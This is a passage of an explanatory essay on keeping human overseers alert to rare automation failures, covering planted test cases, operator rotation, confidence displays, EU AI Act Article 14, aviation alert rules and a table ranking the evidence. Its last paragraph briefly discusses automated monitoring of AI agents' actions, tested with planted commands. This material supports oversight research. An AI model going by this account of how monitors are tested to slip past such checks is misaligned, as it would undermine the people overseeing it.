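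In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found some support for planting test cases among the real ones. Brief periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep looking for rare targets afterward, even without feedback. They also found that rarity mainly made people less willing to report a target, rather than less able to see it. Planted cases therefore probably work by making screeners more willing to report a target, which leads to fewer misses but more false alarms. The extra false alarms are usually acceptable at an airport, where a second search takes a few minutes.

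Planting faults could also make alarms worth answering. If only one alarm in 102 is real, adding ten planted faults for every 102 alarms would make about one alarm in ten worth a response. Operators would need a reason to care about the planted faults, and they might learn to recognize them. They could also mistake a real emergency for a test, which would be worse than having no tests.

Planted cases also let an employer measure performance without waiting for an accident. Estimating one person's catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 60 planted cases if the rate is near 80%. An employer that plants one case per person each month would need five years to estimate one person's rate that precisely, but only a month to estimate the average for a team of 60.

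Rotating operators can reduce tiredness, but it doesn't make real problems less rare. In Norman Mackworth's 1948 studies, people watching for tiny jumps of a clock hand missed about 16% in the first half-hour and 26% in the next. Alternating half-hour periods of watching and rest prevented the decline. But when Daniela Buser and colleagues tested professional X-ray screeners in 2020, detection stayed stable over an hour even without breaks. Mackworth's task was much duller than searching a bag, so how often to rotate probably depends on the job. Operators can also fail to pass on information at each shift change, such as which alarms they had shelved.

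### Showing how confident the system is

An automated system can display its own confidence, so the operator knows when to check it. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this in 2006 on 30 flight instructors, who used an imperfect aid to deal with ice on a simulated aircraft. Pilots who saw continuously updated estimates of the aid's confidence stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. They were also more likely to reverse a decision that wasn't working.

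In a 2013 study by Tove Helldin and colleagues, 59 drivers used an automated car in simulated snow. Drivers who were shown a display of the car's uncertainty took over faster when necessary, but they also spent more time looking away from the road. Looking away is efficient as long as the display is right. If the display shows low uncertainty when the car is wrong, these drivers may be worse off than drivers without the display.

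A confidence display is also useful only if the person knows something the system doesn't. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that confidence scores helped people decide when to trust an AI model's predictions, but the scores alone didn't make the joint decisions more accurate.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

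The article was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. The Council and the European Parliament have since backed delaying it to December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and policing, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak remedy if Parasuraman and Manzey were right that instructions don't prevent this bias. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argued in 2025 that the duty would be hard to enforce and that its focus on suppliers neglects causes in the workplace. For example, a supplier can write a good warning in the manual without knowing that a customer gives each reviewer 20 seconds per case. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers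 catch.

Aviation rules deal more directly with alarms. In the United States, airliner designers must minimize the effects of false and nuisance alerts, prevent unnecessary ones, and give pilots a way to silence alerts caused by a fault in the alerting system. Pilots must not be able to silence an alert by accident or reflex, and the cockpit must clearly show that it is off. This last requirement is especially good because pilots could otherwise take the silence to mean that the aircraft is safe.

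However, the rule sets no maximum share of false alerts and no minimum for how often pilots should respond to true ones. This leaves some flexibility for alerts as different as a fire warning and an open door, but it also means an aircraft can meet the rule without anyone measuring how years of false alerts affect the crew's response.

### How strong the evidence is

The measures are hard to rank by the size of their effects because the kinds of evidence for them differ greatly. The table lists them roughly from strongest to weakest evidence on whether they help people respond better or notice more failures.

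| Measure | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quick, conclusive checks | Several controlled experiments | Mostly students, and at least 10% of alarms were true |
| Likelihood alarms | Several controlled experiments | Fewer needless responses, but not clearly fewer misses |
| Planted test cases | Experiments with rare targets | Visual search, not supervision of automation |
| Confidence displays | Simulator studies with pilots and drivers | Little evidence on confident errors |
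| Periodic manual control | One experiment | Followed people for only 40 minutes |
| Stricter threshold | One direct comparison | Scored misses and false alarms equally |
| Failure training | Experiments, one with a week's delay | Seems specific to the failure practiced |
| Alarm reviews and target rates | Simulator tests of alarm rates | Count alarms more often than good responses |
| Combined sensors | Recorded hospital alarms | No operators took part |
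| Duty to be aware of bias | None that measures catch rates | May change paperwork more than behavior |

A measure low in the table can still be a good choice. Combined sensors are near the bottom only because the test had no operators. They reduce false alarms regardless of what operators think of them, and their main drawback is easy to measure in advance by counting the true alarms they would remove. Failure training ranks higher, but an employer can't tell whether it still works a year later without retesting people.

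Automated review of AI agents' actions is hard to place in the table because it replaces most of the human responses instead of improving them. Anthropic used planted commands to compare it directly with people, and few of the other measures have had such a comparison in realistic work. A plant could run a similar test by inserting the same simulated faults before and after an alarm review and counting how many the operators catch each time.
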